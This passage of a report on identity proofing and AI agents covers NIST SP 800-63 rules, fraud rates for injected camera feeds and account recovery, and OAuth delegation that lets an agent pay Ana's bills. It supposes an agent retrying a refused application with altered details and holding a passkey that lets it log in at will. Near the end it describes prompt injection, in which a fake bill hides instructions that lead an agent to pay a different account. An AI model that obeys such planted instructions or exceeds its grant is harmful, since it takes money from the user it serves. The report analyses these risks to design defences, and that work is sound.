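Multiplying the error rates of separate checks gives the overall error rate only if beating one check doesn't help the attacker beat the next. But the licence photo, selfie and liveness video all reach the provider through the same phone, so an attacker who controls its camera feed can probably replace all three.

Suppose that, on such a phone, forged licences pass 60 percent of the time and generated faces pass 50 percent. These figures are invented, since NIST sets no error limit for injected media. The attacker would succeed on 30 percent of attempts, more than 40 times the figure for independent checks, and would have a 66 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts. A bank that multiplied its vendors' results from ordinary presentation tests would not arrive at this rate, because the camera worked normally in those tests.

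A stolen phone causes a similar problem. Ana's text messages, email and digital wallet may all be on it, so a thief who can unlock it may pass three checks at once. An attacker can also persuade the phone company to move her number to another device. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, that providers check whether a number has moved recently and how long the phone account has existed.

Checks that don't run through the applicant's phone restore some independence. A lookup in the state's licence records gives the same answer whatever the camera shows. If only one in 20 of the attackers who control their camera feed also has a complete set of current licence details, a lookup that asks for all of them cuts the 30 percent to 1.5 percent. But one data breach can supply those details for thousands of people, and a second lookup for the same details then adds very little, though a mailed code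 still helps.

### Limiting attempts

Under NIST's rules, after five consecutive failed biometric logins, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets NIST's requirements, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with the liveness check, it must switch biometric login off.

NIST's fraud, security and biometric rules for proofing set no fixed limit on attempts. NIST requires providers to defend against automated attacks, for example by detecting bots, and to look for warning signs in the applicant's connection, such as a blocklisted internet address. It recommends but does not require device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its hardware and software, and velocity checks, which look for unusual bursts of activity. A relying party that wants a fixed limit should therefore put one in the contract.

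A limit of three attempts per identity would protect Ana from someone who keeps trying her name, but it would not stop a gang that tries 1,000 stolen identities once each. At the rates in the table, that gang would open about seven accounts with fakes of the victims' faces and about 96 with its own members' portraits. A limit of three attempts per device would force the gang to find 334 devices, or software that convincingly imitates them. Searching existing subscribers for the same face should stop most of the 96, since the gang would soon run out of new faces.

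Honest people need some retries. If the software wrongly refuses 10 percent of licences, 3 percent of live faces at the liveness check and 1 percent at the match, about 14 percent of honest applicants fail their first attempt. Three independent attempts would cut that to about 0.25 percent but triple the forger's chance from 0.7 to 2.1 percent. In practice, honest applicants tend to fail again for the same reason, such as a scratched licence or a dark room. After the third failure, it makes more sense to send the applicant to staff than to allow a fourth attempt. It also makes sense to send applicants to staff when a device reaches its limit, since the residents of a shelter may all apply on one tablet.

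### Attaching the login to the right person

Once Ana passes, the provider has to make sure that only she gets the login. She can register a passkey in the same session, or the provider can send a security key to her validated address or hand one over on site. If she sets up the login in a later session, NIST requires the provider to confirm that the same person has returned, either with a continuation code or by comparing a biometric sample with the one from proofing. Otherwise an attacker could let Ana do the proofing and then attach his own key to her account.

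An intruder can also gain lasting access by adding an authenticator after enrolment. NIST requires the subscriber to log in before adding one, generally at the highest assurance level the account supports, and requires the provider to send a notice by a separate route. The provider must support at least two notification addresses per account, at least one of them validated during proofing.

These notices help only if they reach Ana. Subscribers can update their own notification addresses, so an intruder may try to replace hers first. Whenever an address changes, a bank should notify both the old and new addresses and delay large transfers for a few days.

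Moving to a new phone gives attackers another opening. The provider may issue a single-use code that links the new device to the account and expires within ten minutes. An attacker can trick Ana into reading her code aloud or approving a code from his own device. NIST considers scanning a code from a logged-in session safer because the code usually contains the provider's web address, which makes it harder to send Ana to a fake site.

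### Account recovery as a way around proofing

People lose phones, so every provider needs a way to let them back into their accounts. NIST recognises four methods: a code the subscriber saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted friend or relative, and repeating part of the identity proofing. For an account that supports login at AAL2, the subscriber must supply two codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and one working authenticator, or go through proofing again.

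The last option lets an attacker who can't steal Ana's passkey claim to have lost it and attack the selfie check instead. He may face fewer checks than a new applicant, because NIST lets the provider repeat only the verification step if it kept a good enough copy of Ana's evidence or a biometric sample. Where that step is a face match, the attacker needs no forged document. At NIST's limit, his chance of success is about 7 percent per attempt and about 52 percent over ten attempts. The chance per attempt is ten times that of a forger who has to beat both the document check and the face match.

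A stronger login doesn't necessarily fix this. If Ana uses a security key that meets AAL3 but the provider proofed her at IAL2, the recovery rules are the same as for AAL2. Recovery requires a comparison with the biometric sample collected on site only if the account was proofed at IAL3.

NIST requires a notification after every recovery, and for AAL3 accounts it must also go by post. NIST also accepts that recovery may involve long waits. A bank could use the wait to block new payees and large transfers until Ana has had a chance to object. These restrictions would be hard on an honest customer whose phone broke the day before rent was due, so the bank should let such customers complete recovery sooner at a branch. Better still, it can persuade customers to register two authenticators at the start, which NIST recommends because it makes recovery rarer.

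### Watching what the account does

Payments can expose an impostor whose document and face passed every check. FinCEN (2024) issued an alert on deepfake fraud, based partly on the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions must file. According to the alert, institutions often found generated identity documents when they reviewed account-opening files a second time. Investigators could sometimes match an ID photo to an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

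Institutions found other fakes through unusual account activity. FinCEN's alert lists an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile, apparent coordination among similar accounts, rapid transactions on a new account, and large payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges. It also lists a sign that appears during proofing, when an applicant keeps reporting technical glitches or asks to change the method of communication as the live check begins. FinCEN says none of these signs proves fraud, and many honest people have bad internet connections.

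The bank should report what it learns to the proofing provider. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* points out that payment fraud data can reveal weaknesses in proofing. If the bank finds one account with a generated portrait, the provider can search for others that share its device, photo background or document template. The bank and the provider need an arrangement for sharing this information. NIST requires relying parties to give providers a contact for fraud data, but only recommends that they report the results of their investigations.

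### What to count

NIST requires organisations to run a documented programme of continuous evaluation and recommends metrics for it. For proofing, these include the share of users who pass, fail or give up, broken down by proofing type, and the failure rate at each step. An "adjusted" fail rate leaves out failures that the organisation suspects were fraudulent. For example, if 1,080 of 10,000 applicants fail and staff suspect 90 of them of fraud, about 990 honest people were probably turned away.

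NIST reports confirmed, suspected and user-reported fraud separately, each as a percentage of all proofing and login events combined. This can make bad proofing look good. A bank with 10,000 new applications, a million logins and 50 fraudulent enrolments would report fraud in 0.005 percent of events, although 0.5 percent of the applications led to fraudulent enrolments. NIST also suggests counting fraud for each type of proofing. A relying party should ask for those counts and for the number of people who passed each type. It should track account recoveries in the same way, since a sudden rise may mean that attackers have found the recovery process.

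These metrics don't count impostors whom nobody has noticed. To estimate their number, the bank can track everyone who enrolled in a given month over the following year, and re-examine a random sample of accepted accounts. The re-examination should use evidence that the original process didn't, such as a call to the licence's issuer, because running the same software on the same pictures would reveal very little. If the bank re-examines 1,000 accounts and finds no impostor, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 27 in 9,000 accounts. NIST also recommends periodic independent tests of fraud controls, in which testers attack the live process as a criminal would.

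### How much fraud there is

Official sources describe the methods better than the volume. FinCEN saw reports of suspected deepfakes increase from 2023 into 2024, but its alert gives no count. FinCEN does confirm that criminals opened accounts with identities that institutions suspected were AI-generated, and used them to launder the proceeds of other frauds. The reports record suspicions and omit any fakes that institutions didn't notice. Criminal cases provide firmer numbers for single offenders, such as the 47 accounts at ABN AMRO. The figure of at least 10,000 OnlyFake documents refers to sales, not accounts opened.

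Vendors publish far more numbers, usually counts of the attacks they caught. The most detailed recent report is Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* (Entrust, 2026), released in November and covering the year to August 2026. It reports that document fraud fell from 3.1 to 2.5 percent, while deepfake detections rose 165 percent, to one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year. Physical counterfeits made up 61 percent of the document fraud Entrust detected, so forged cards are still in use, though generated images may be harder to detect.

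A rise in detections can mean that fraud is getting worse or that defences are getting better. The figures below are invented.

| | Attacks | Share detected | Detected | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Next year, if detection improves | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Next year, if the fakes improve | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 2,400 |

Detections rise in both scenarios for the next year, but successful fraud falls by four-fifths in one and almost quintuples in the other. A vendor that counts only the fraud it detects can't tell which scenario it is in.

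Growth figures also depend on how many checks the vendor ran. Entrust reports that the volume of injection attacks grew 224 percent but their rate rose only 40 percent. If both figures describe the same checks, Entrust ran about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before, and that growth accounts for most of the extra attacks. The year before, Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) also gave an increase of 40 percent. The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks* gives a rise of 741 percent in injection attacks on Apple's iOS devices during 2025, which could mean a rise from 100 attacks to 841 or from 100,000 to 841,000.

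Vendors also disagree about how common identity fraud is. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 22.49 percent of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of 2026, whereas Entrust's rate for the sector is 5.8 percent. Differences in clients, definitions or detectors could explain the fourfold gap. A bank shouldn't use either number as its own fraud rate. Both companies sell identity checks and benefit if buyers are worried, although Entrust also reports an 81 percent fall in fraud rates at traditional banks since 2024.

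Entrust's report attributes 52 percent of banking fraud to takeovers of existing accounts and 48 percent to new accounts. A bank that spends its whole fraud budget on the application process would ignore about half the problem.

### When the real person passes the check

These calculations assume that an attacker has to pretend to be someone else. If a criminal gets Ana to apply herself, there is no forgery to detect. At the failure rates used above for honest applicants, she passes on her first attempt about 86 percent of the time, more than 120 times as often as a forger who has to beat both checks. Better detection of fakes therefore gives criminals a reason to recruit or deceive real people.

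There are signs that they are doing so. Entrust says social engineering grew from 0.34 to 4.06 percent of all fraud reports in two years, though better recognition and labelling may explain part of the increase. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) covers research by Socure, another vendor, which suggests that AI is drawing more consumers into fraud and that offenders use genuine identities to evade traditional checks.

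Some people open an account and sell the login, or let a friend or relative use their identity, and they ignore the notice of enrolment. NIST's login levels don't prevent such sharing, but a bank can make it less convenient by tying the account to a key that can't leave the phone. The seller must then hand over the phone or approve each login, whereas a passkey that syncs between devices is easier to pass on. Asking for a new selfie before a large transfer has a similar effect, because the buyer has to find the seller each time, but the seller can charge for that too.

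The bank's best evidence is likely to be a change of control soon after opening. The account moves to a new device and phone number, strangers pay money in, and it leaves within minutes. A customer who starts using an AI agent might also log in from an unfamiliar computer, so the bank should look at where the money goes before it blocks anyone.

A person whom criminals deceive into enrolling may think the selfie is part of a job application. In this case, the notice of enrolment can work if it arrives before the account can move money. The app can also ask applicants whether someone told them to open the account, and check for remote-control software during the session. Entrust warns that criminals coach victims to answer such questions, so a reassuring answer shouldn't override other warning signs.

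An automated check can't show whether someone standing behind the phone is threatening the applicant. Staff at on-site sessions may notice signs of distress, and NIST requires that they have a way to flag suspected fraud covertly, so that they don't alert the person who brought the applicant. Some staff will also take bribes, so providers must have controls to detect collusion by employees who can influence a decision.

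In a bank's records, a person who sold an account can look the same as one whom a criminal tricked into opening it. Both passed the identity check with their own face, and stolen money went through both accounts. If the bank reports and blacklists everyone whose records look like this, it will punish some victims and discourage others from coming forward. NIST requires providers to let people report that they have been victims, and to investigate those reports. A prompt report, messages from someone posing as an employer, and no payment to the account holder would all be good reasons to believe the person.

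## Deciding which proofing steps an AI agent may do for an applicant

Ana could ask an AI agent to open the bank account for her. The agent would find out which documents the bank accepts, fill in the form, and ask her only for what it didn't have. She may have a good reason to want this, such as poor eyesight or limited English. But the bank would receive an application filled in by software, as it does in a mass enrolment attack.

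### What the standard allows

In its proofing volume, NIST uses "subject" and "person" only for natural persons, and it defines an applicant as a subject going through proofing. An agent therefore can't be the applicant, and no provider can proof one at any assurance level. The definitions determine whose identity the provider checks, but not who may fill in the form. NIST doesn't forbid applicants from using software, and browsers have filled in addresses for years.

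The role in the standard closest to a helper is the *process assistant*, an individual who provides services such as translation, transcription or accessibility support. NIST sets no requirements for process assistants because they take no part in decisions. An AI agent doesn't fit this role because it isn't an individual and makes choices an interpreter wouldn't, such as which document to submit or whether to try again after a refusal. It can't be an applicant reference either, because references must pass proofing themselves.

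Providers have some room to support agents. NIST requires them to evaluate the risks of each proofing option they offer, including "assistance mechanisms", and to add fraud controls where appropriate. The term "assistance mechanisms" seems broad enough to cover a documented way for agents to fill in forms.

### How bot defences treat a helpful agent

NIST requires defences such as bot detection to stop attackers who use scripts to enrol large numbers of people. Ana's agent would enrol only Ana, with her permission, but bot detectors check for automation and can't determine whether she authorised it. The Better Identity Coalition made this point to NIST, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The coalition wants standards that let firms tell humans, authorised agents and malicious bots apart.

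Other fraud checks could also stop the agent, especially if it runs in a data centre. The agent's browser may look like a device emulator, and its internet address may be on a blocklist. If the provider restricts traffic by location, as NIST suggests for catching false claims of residence, Ana may seem to be in the wrong state. Thousands of people using the same agent service may appear to share one device.

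Suppose 500 honest applicants use agents, 100 applications come from attack bots, and the detector flags 90 percent of both groups. It would flag 450 honest people and 90 attackers, so five out of six flagged applications would be legitimate. These figures are invented, but the share of honest people among those flagged will rise as more people use agents.

An agent told to finish the job might also respond to a refusal by retrying with Ana's old address and then her maiden name, which would look like a thief correcting stolen data. A well-designed agent would stop at the first refusal and tell Ana.

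Refusing every agent that identifies itself could also make agents harder to recognise, because their makers would have a reason to make them look human. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that firms may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the user has shared credentials with the agent. It concludes that in consumer settings the secure path must also be the easy one.

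### Clerical and personal steps

An agent can safely do a step that only passes information along, but it shouldn't do a step that provides evidence about the applicant, because the evidence would then be about the agent.

| Step | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which documents the provider accepts | Agent | A mistake wastes time but proves nothing false |
| Enter name, address and licence number | Agent, with Ana reviewing the result | The provider checks the details against records, whoever typed them |
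| Send a signed credential that Ana has unlocked | Agent | The signature would expose any change |
| Consent to the use of biometrics or to a recording | Ana | NIST requires the applicant's own consent |
| Photograph the document and the face | Ana, with the agent giving directions | Live capture tests whether both are present |
| Unlock a credential in a wallet | Ana | Unlocking is what ties the credential to its holder |
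| Return a code or the amount of a test deposit | Ana | The provider takes this as proof that she controls the phone or account |
| Register a passkey or other authenticator | Ana | Whoever holds it can use the account |

NIST already treats data entry as less sensitive than the other steps. Even at an IAL3 kiosk, the applicant may enter personal details without the proofing agent present.

Clerical steps still carry some risk. An agent could be fooled into entering Ana's Social Security number on a website that imitates the bank's. The company that runs the agent may also see the number. NIST encourages providers to limit the spread of Social Security numbers to third parties, but a provider has no control over a company that Ana chose.

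Consent is easy to get wrong because it takes one click. If the agent clicks "I agree", the provider records consent from an applicant who may never have seen the question. NIST describes consent as a way of sharing risk with the applicant, and advises relying on it only when the applicant can reasonably be expected to assess that risk. The provider can ask for consent on the camera screen just before the selfie, when the applicant has to be there anyway.

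The passkey matters most in the long run. If the agent registers one in its own storage, it can log in to Ana's account at any time, and she may need account recovery to get in without the agent. An agent could also register a passkey in a later session if it had saved Ana's continuation code, which NIST intends applicants to keep offline.

### Codes that an agent can read

A provider texts Ana a code because only someone holding her phone should be able to read it. If her agent can read her messages, a correct code shows only that something with access to them took part, and Ana may not know the application exists. Test deposits have the same weakness if the agent can see her bank statements, as does logging in to an existing account if the agent has the password.

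How much this matters depends on the assurance level. At IAL1, a phone account and a texted code can be enough, so an agent with Ana's details and access to her messages could complete the process without her. At IAL2, she might combine her licence with her phone account. The agent could then handle the phone check, and only the licence and the selfie would be evidence that she took part. NIST doesn't accept emailed codes as verification at either level, but providers may use them to confirm that an email address works.

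Criminals can exploit this by taking over the agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a texted code stops 95 of every 100 impostors who have a victim's details. If 20 of the 100 got those details by taking over an agent that also reads the victim's texts, the code will stop none of those 20 and 76 of the other 80, so 24 impostors will get past it instead of five.

A letter is harder for an agent to intercept, unless Ana uses a service that scans her post. That risk gives providers another reason to follow NIST's recommendation to check whether an address is a known virtual post office box. The notice of enrolment also works better by post, because an agent tidying Ana's messages might archive a notice sent to her phone before she reads it.

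The provider can't tell whether the applicant or an agent read a code. When it knows an agent is involved, it should rely on a step the agent can't do, such as a live face comparison or a wallet that the applicant unlocks with a fingerprint. A PIN is weaker because the applicant may have told it to the agent.

### Does a power of attorney offer a model?

Banks have long dealt with people who act for others. If Ana's brother opens an account in her name under a power of attorney, which authorises him to act for her, American regulators' guidance on customer identification treats him as her agent and Ana as the customer. The bank must therefore verify Ana's identity. If Ana lacks legal capacity, the person who opens the account for her, such as a guardian, is the customer. When a company opens an account, the company is the customer, but the bank may also need information about the people who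 control the account if it can't otherwise verify the company.

Under FATF's standards, firms should check that anyone acting for a customer is authorized to do so, and should identify that person and verify their identity.

Part of this applies to software too. Ana would still be the customer, and the bank could ask for evidence of what she had authorised, a question that mostly arises after proofing. But the bank couldn't identify the agent the way it would identify her brother. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said even the government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents.

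Giving agents identifiers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Ana's brother can be sued or sent to prison if he abuses her trust, which gives him a reason to stay within his authority. Software faces no such penalty, so its limits have to come from technical controls. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that systems without such controls "act to the limits of what they can do". The bank could pursue the company that makes the agent, but only if it could identify that company and show that the software was at fault.

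For the clerical steps, a tool is a better comparison for the AI agent. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. On that view, Ana submits the application and is responsible for checking it.

Neither comparison justifies letting software do the personal steps. NIST mentions a notarised power of attorney only as evidence of the relationship between an applicant and someone vouching for them, and says that person doesn't act for the applicant in proofing. Ana's brother therefore couldn't take a selfie in her place, even with a valid power of attorney, and it would be odd to give software more authority than him.

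A guardian's case is different because the person they represent may be unable to authorise anyone, including an AI agent. The guardian could use an agent to fill in the form, but the bank would still have to identify the guardian. Company officers are a simpler case because an officer can prove her own identity, establish her role, and let software fill in the forms. NIST recommends letting one person manage both a personal and a business role without opening a second account.

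### Assistance or a human at the keyboard

The accessibility case for agents is strong. Screen readers and voice control already read forms aloud and press buttons, so the line between assistive technology and an agent is hard to draw. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible, and NIST expects identity providers to comply with it. If Ana's daughter sat beside her and typed, a bot detector would not flag it. Refusing software that does the same work would be hardest on disabled people who live alone. An agent might be safer than a relative, since family members sometimes steal identities.

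Fraud teams reasonably worry that agents would make it easier to attempt fraud in volume. Suppose an application takes ten minutes, seven of them clerical, and a gang tries 1,000 stolen identities with the 0.7 percent chance of success calculated earlier. The gang would spend about 167 hours opening seven accounts by hand, or 24 hours each. If an agent did the clerical part, the gang would spend 50 hours, or about seven hours per account, which is 70 percent less labour.

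Requiring a human to type the application provides almost no evidence of whose identity is being used, and attackers who can disguise their bots already get around it. Dropping the requirement would lose some protection, but limits on applications per device or agent service would replace part of it. If those limits work, the fraud team should let agents do the typing at IAL2 when a face comparison or an unlocked credential still requires the applicant to take part. The case for requiring a human to type is stronger at IAL1, where a code may be the only other obstacle.

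### A small amendment

NIST's current work on agents won't soon settle which proofing steps an agent may do for an applicant. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that businesses use internally and leaves public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that respondents to a separate NIST consultation on securing agents agreed that SP 800-63 was the foundation but incomplete for agents.

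An amendment to the proofing volume could be short:

1. Applicants may use software to find requirements, enter information and transmit credentials. The software is neither an applicant nor a process assistant, and the applicant must review the details before submitting them.
2. The applicant must personally give consent, take part in live capture, unlock credentials, return verification codes and register authenticators.
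3. Providers must state whether they accept such software. Their bot defences must offer a person whose software they block another way to finish.
4. If a provider knows that software can read the applicant's messages, it must not count a code sent there as verification, and it must send the notice of enrolment by another route.
5. The provider must record that software assisted and make this known to relying parties.

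The last rule needs a privacy limit. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying AI agents affects the people they act for. If many users of form-filling agents are disabled, a record that an agent helped could become a rough marker of disability. The provider should record that software helped but not ask why, and relying parties shouldn't treat the record as a sign of fraud.

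Providers couldn't fully enforce the second rule, because they can't see who clicks a button or reads a code. But agent makers would still know from the rule where their software must stop and hand the phone back to Ana.

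## Tying an AI agent to a verified person

Suppose Ana wants an AI agent to pay the electricity bill for her flat in Lisbon from her account, up to 100 euros a month. The bank has already verified her identity at IAL2, but it also needs to know that she authorised these payments and that the software requesting them is the software she chose. This requires *delegation*, in which a person verifiably grants an agent limited authority to act in their name.

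### Why Ana shouldn't share her login

The quickest way to set this up is for Ana to give the agent her password or let it work in a browser where she has already logged in. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used sign-in standard OpenID Connect, calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), because the bank can't see that an agent is involved.

An agent with Ana's login can do anything she can. If she has 12,000 euros in her account and wants the agent to spend no more than 100, only the agent's own compliance enforces that limit. The bank logs every payment as Ana's, so if she disputes one, neither side can show whether she or the agent made it. She can't stop the agent without changing her login or ending her sessions. NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and worries most about financial transactions and health information,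 where people need proof of who did what.

A passkey helps only partly, because an agent can use the session after Ana logs in with her fingerprint, and the bank may not notice that the agent is acting instead of her. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity verification, argues that an agent can satisfy all three classic authentication factors (something you know, something you have and something you are) through legitimate delegation. That is an overstatement for fingerprints, which an agent cannot provide itself.

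Developers often instead give agents an API key, a long password for software. NIST points out that the key works for anyone who has it, usually gives broad access, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### Ana's grant, step by step

The usual alternative is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. The app gets a *token*, a piece of data that a service accepts as evidence of limited permission, and never receives the user's password. In Ana's case, the bank issues the token and also runs the payment service that accepts it.

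The process starts with the account that Ana opened when the bank verified her identity. The company behind the agent has registered it with the bank, and the copy that works for Ana has its own pair of cryptographic keys. The agent sends her browser to the bank's website with an authorization request. Ordinary OAuth requests use short labels such as "payments", which would cover far more than one electricity bill. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the agent specify the payee, amount and currency.

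The bank then asks Ana to log in with her passkey, even if she is already logged in. If the agent were operating her browser, an open session might let it approve its own request. The fresh login protects her only if the agent doesn't hold a passkey for the account, so applicants should register their authenticators themselves.

The bank then asks Ana for her consent. It shows her the agent's name, the company that runs it, the payee, the monthly limit and the end date, and she approves with her fingerprint. The bank should also look up who owns the payee's account, because a fake bill could have tricked the agent into asking to pay the wrong account.

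The bank sends the agent a single-use code, which the agent exchanges for a token with these contents:

| Part of the token | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Person | An identifier for Ana |
| Agent | An identifier for the agent |
| Where it works | The bank's payment service only |
| Permission | Pay the named electricity company |
| Limit | 100 euros per calendar month |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after the bank issues it |
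| Key | A hash of the agent's public key |
| Grant | A reference to Ana's approval, which lasts a year |

A token that names both Ana and the agent distinguishes delegation from impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends this kind of token because it gives auditors a link between Ana and the agent from the first step.

A ten-minute access token is of little use to a thief, but the agent needs a new one for each bill. The bank therefore also gives the agent a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens until the grant ends. The bank replaces the refresh token at each exchange, so if someone presents an old one, it may have been stolen and the bank can cancel the grant.

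The agent also has to prove that it holds its private key. It signs each request with that key, using a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), and the bank checks the signature against the key named in the token. Someone who has copied only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants.

In June, the agent pays a bill of 84 euros. When it asks to pay another 30 euros on 20 June, the bank refuses because the total would be 114 euros, above the 100-euro limit. The bank has to track this total across the whole grant. If it applied the limit to each token separately, an agent that renewed its token every ten minutes would receive 4,320 tokens in June and could spend 432,000 euros without exceeding the limit on any of them.

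The bank logs Ana's approval and each payment as separate events. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for this kind of record, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, so that organisations can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility.

If Ana changes her mind, she cancels the grant in the bank's app, and her passkey and any other agents keep working. The agent's last token might stay valid for up to ten minutes, unless the payment service checks the grant before each payment. Ana's bank already has to look up the monthly total, so it can easily check the grant at the same time.

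### Which parts are standards

Banks can build most of this with published extensions to OAuth. One of them, token exchange, lets software trade a token for another with a different purpose or fewer rights. It also defines how to record in a token which party is acting for the user. The parts specific to AI agents are still drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

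*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed adding the agent's name to the request so that the user consents to a particular agent. No working group had adopted the proposal when its last revision (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) expired in February 2026.

Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta apply existing standards to agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) instead of inventing a protocol. An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September 2026 and replaced it with its own version. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) is the draft closest to Ana's case. It combines the user's consent, tokens tied to one service and one key, and refresh tokens that change with each use. It needs no new token fields, so a bank could probably adopt much of it even if the draft lapses.

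**Workload identity** helps prove which software is making a request. SPIFFE, a framework for this, defines a short-lived cryptographic identity for each running program, and its companion software, SPIRE, issues that identity after checking the machine and the program. A company running thousands of agents could use SPIFFE to ensure that only its own programs get credentials. SPIFFE does not establish whom an agent is working for, and an agent on Ana's laptop would normally run without such a system.

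**The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** is a common way for AI models to reach outside tools and data. Its authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up version of OAuth that *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still listed as a draft in mid-2026. Since MCP's June 2025 revision, an agent must specify which server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the agent's token to another service. A tool that fetches exchange rates therefore can't reuse Ana's bank token. But MCP makes authorization optional, so a service that supports MCP might not check anyone's permission.

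MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which asks the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for a password, which would bring back impersonation. MCP's own rules warn against using it for sensitive information.

**Signed mandates** are an alternative to tokens from the bank. Ana's digital wallet would sign a statement containing the terms of the grant and the agent's public key. Anyone who trusts the wallet could check the statement without asking the bank, which suits agents that deal with many unfamiliar companies. Payment networks are developing similar schemes. SpruceID, which makes software for digital credentials, asked NIST to test signed credentials that carry authority alongside OAuth.

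Limits are harder to enforce this way. If two shops each accept a mandate for 100 euros without contacting anyone, the agent can spend 200. Revocation is also a problem, as it is for a mobile licence, because a signature stays valid after Ana changes her mind. A token is the better choice for her electricity bill because the bank sees every payment.

### Earlier proposals for identifying agents

Researchers first concentrated on identifying AI systems. In "IDs for AI Systems" (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information like safety certifications or past incidents. This would help an investigator find out who runs a misbehaving agent, but it wouldn't show the bank that Ana had authorised a payment.

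*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OpenID Connect to link an agent to the person it acts for. It uses three tokens, which describe the user, the agent, and what the user has delegated to the agent. The paper also suggests that someone with several agents could set her rules in one place and have them apply to all of them. Ana could then set one combined monthly limit for her electricity, phone and shopping agents.

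The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper relies more on existing methods, which it applies to software acting on a user's behalf. The foundation is cautious about how widely those methods have been adopted. In its March 2026 response to a NIST consultation, it describes a mismatch between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

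Most of these proposals now have the same main design, in which the agent has its own identity and key, and a token links it to a person. There is much less agreement on who should issue the agent's identifier and what information should come with it.

### NIST's concept paper and the responses

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, asked these questions in the February 2026 concept paper. Booth and colleagues invited comments until 2 April on possible uses, identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. They asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

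Their three suggested uses for agents are helping office staff, responding to security threats, and developing software. An employer can give these agents identities and watch what they do. Ana's bank can't do that with an agent she chose, so guidance based on these uses will help the bank with tokens and logs but not with deciding which outside agents to trust. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of exploring ways to give consumer agents authenticators tied to a user's identity.

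Since the concept paper, NIST (2026) has finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, in September, and published a post on design principles, in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). Galluzzo was due to explain on 10 November how the more than 600 responses to the concept paper had shaped the next step, a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorization for agents. The project was still "planned" when the talk was announced, so a bank that wants to accept agents in early 2027 will have to write its own rules.

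### When someone tricks the agent

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. Someone could send Ana a fake electricity bill with hidden instructions for her agent to pay a different account. The agent has a genuine grant and signs with its own key, so the bank's identity checks would all pass.

Booth and colleagues ask what can prevent prompt injection and what can limit the damage afterwards. The identity standards they list can mainly help limit the damage. OAuth can't detect a malicious instruction, but Ana's grant names one payee, so the bank would refuse to pay anyone else. If she had let the agent "pay household bills up to 100 euros a month", an attacker could take 600 euros if she didn't notice for six months.

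Bu (2026), in a message to an IETF mailing list, suggests separating the part of the agent that uses credentials from the part that reads text and makes plans. If the planning part requested a payment to the wrong account, a small program holding the key would check the request against the grant and reject it. This should help even if the bank's own limits are loose.

SpruceID compares prompt injection to the presentation attacks that fool liveness checks. In both cases, defenders should expect hostile input and use several layers of protection. The comparison is useful, but liveness checks have an established test method and a NIST limit of 7 percent, while Booth and colleagues propose no equivalent for agents. This makes it hard to compare vendors' claims that their agents "resist prompt injection."

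### When one agent hires another

Ana's agent might use another company's agent to read her bills. The second agent needs to see the bills but doesn't need to make payments. With token exchange, the first agent can ask the bank for a narrower token that names Ana and the second agent and gives permission to read one bill.

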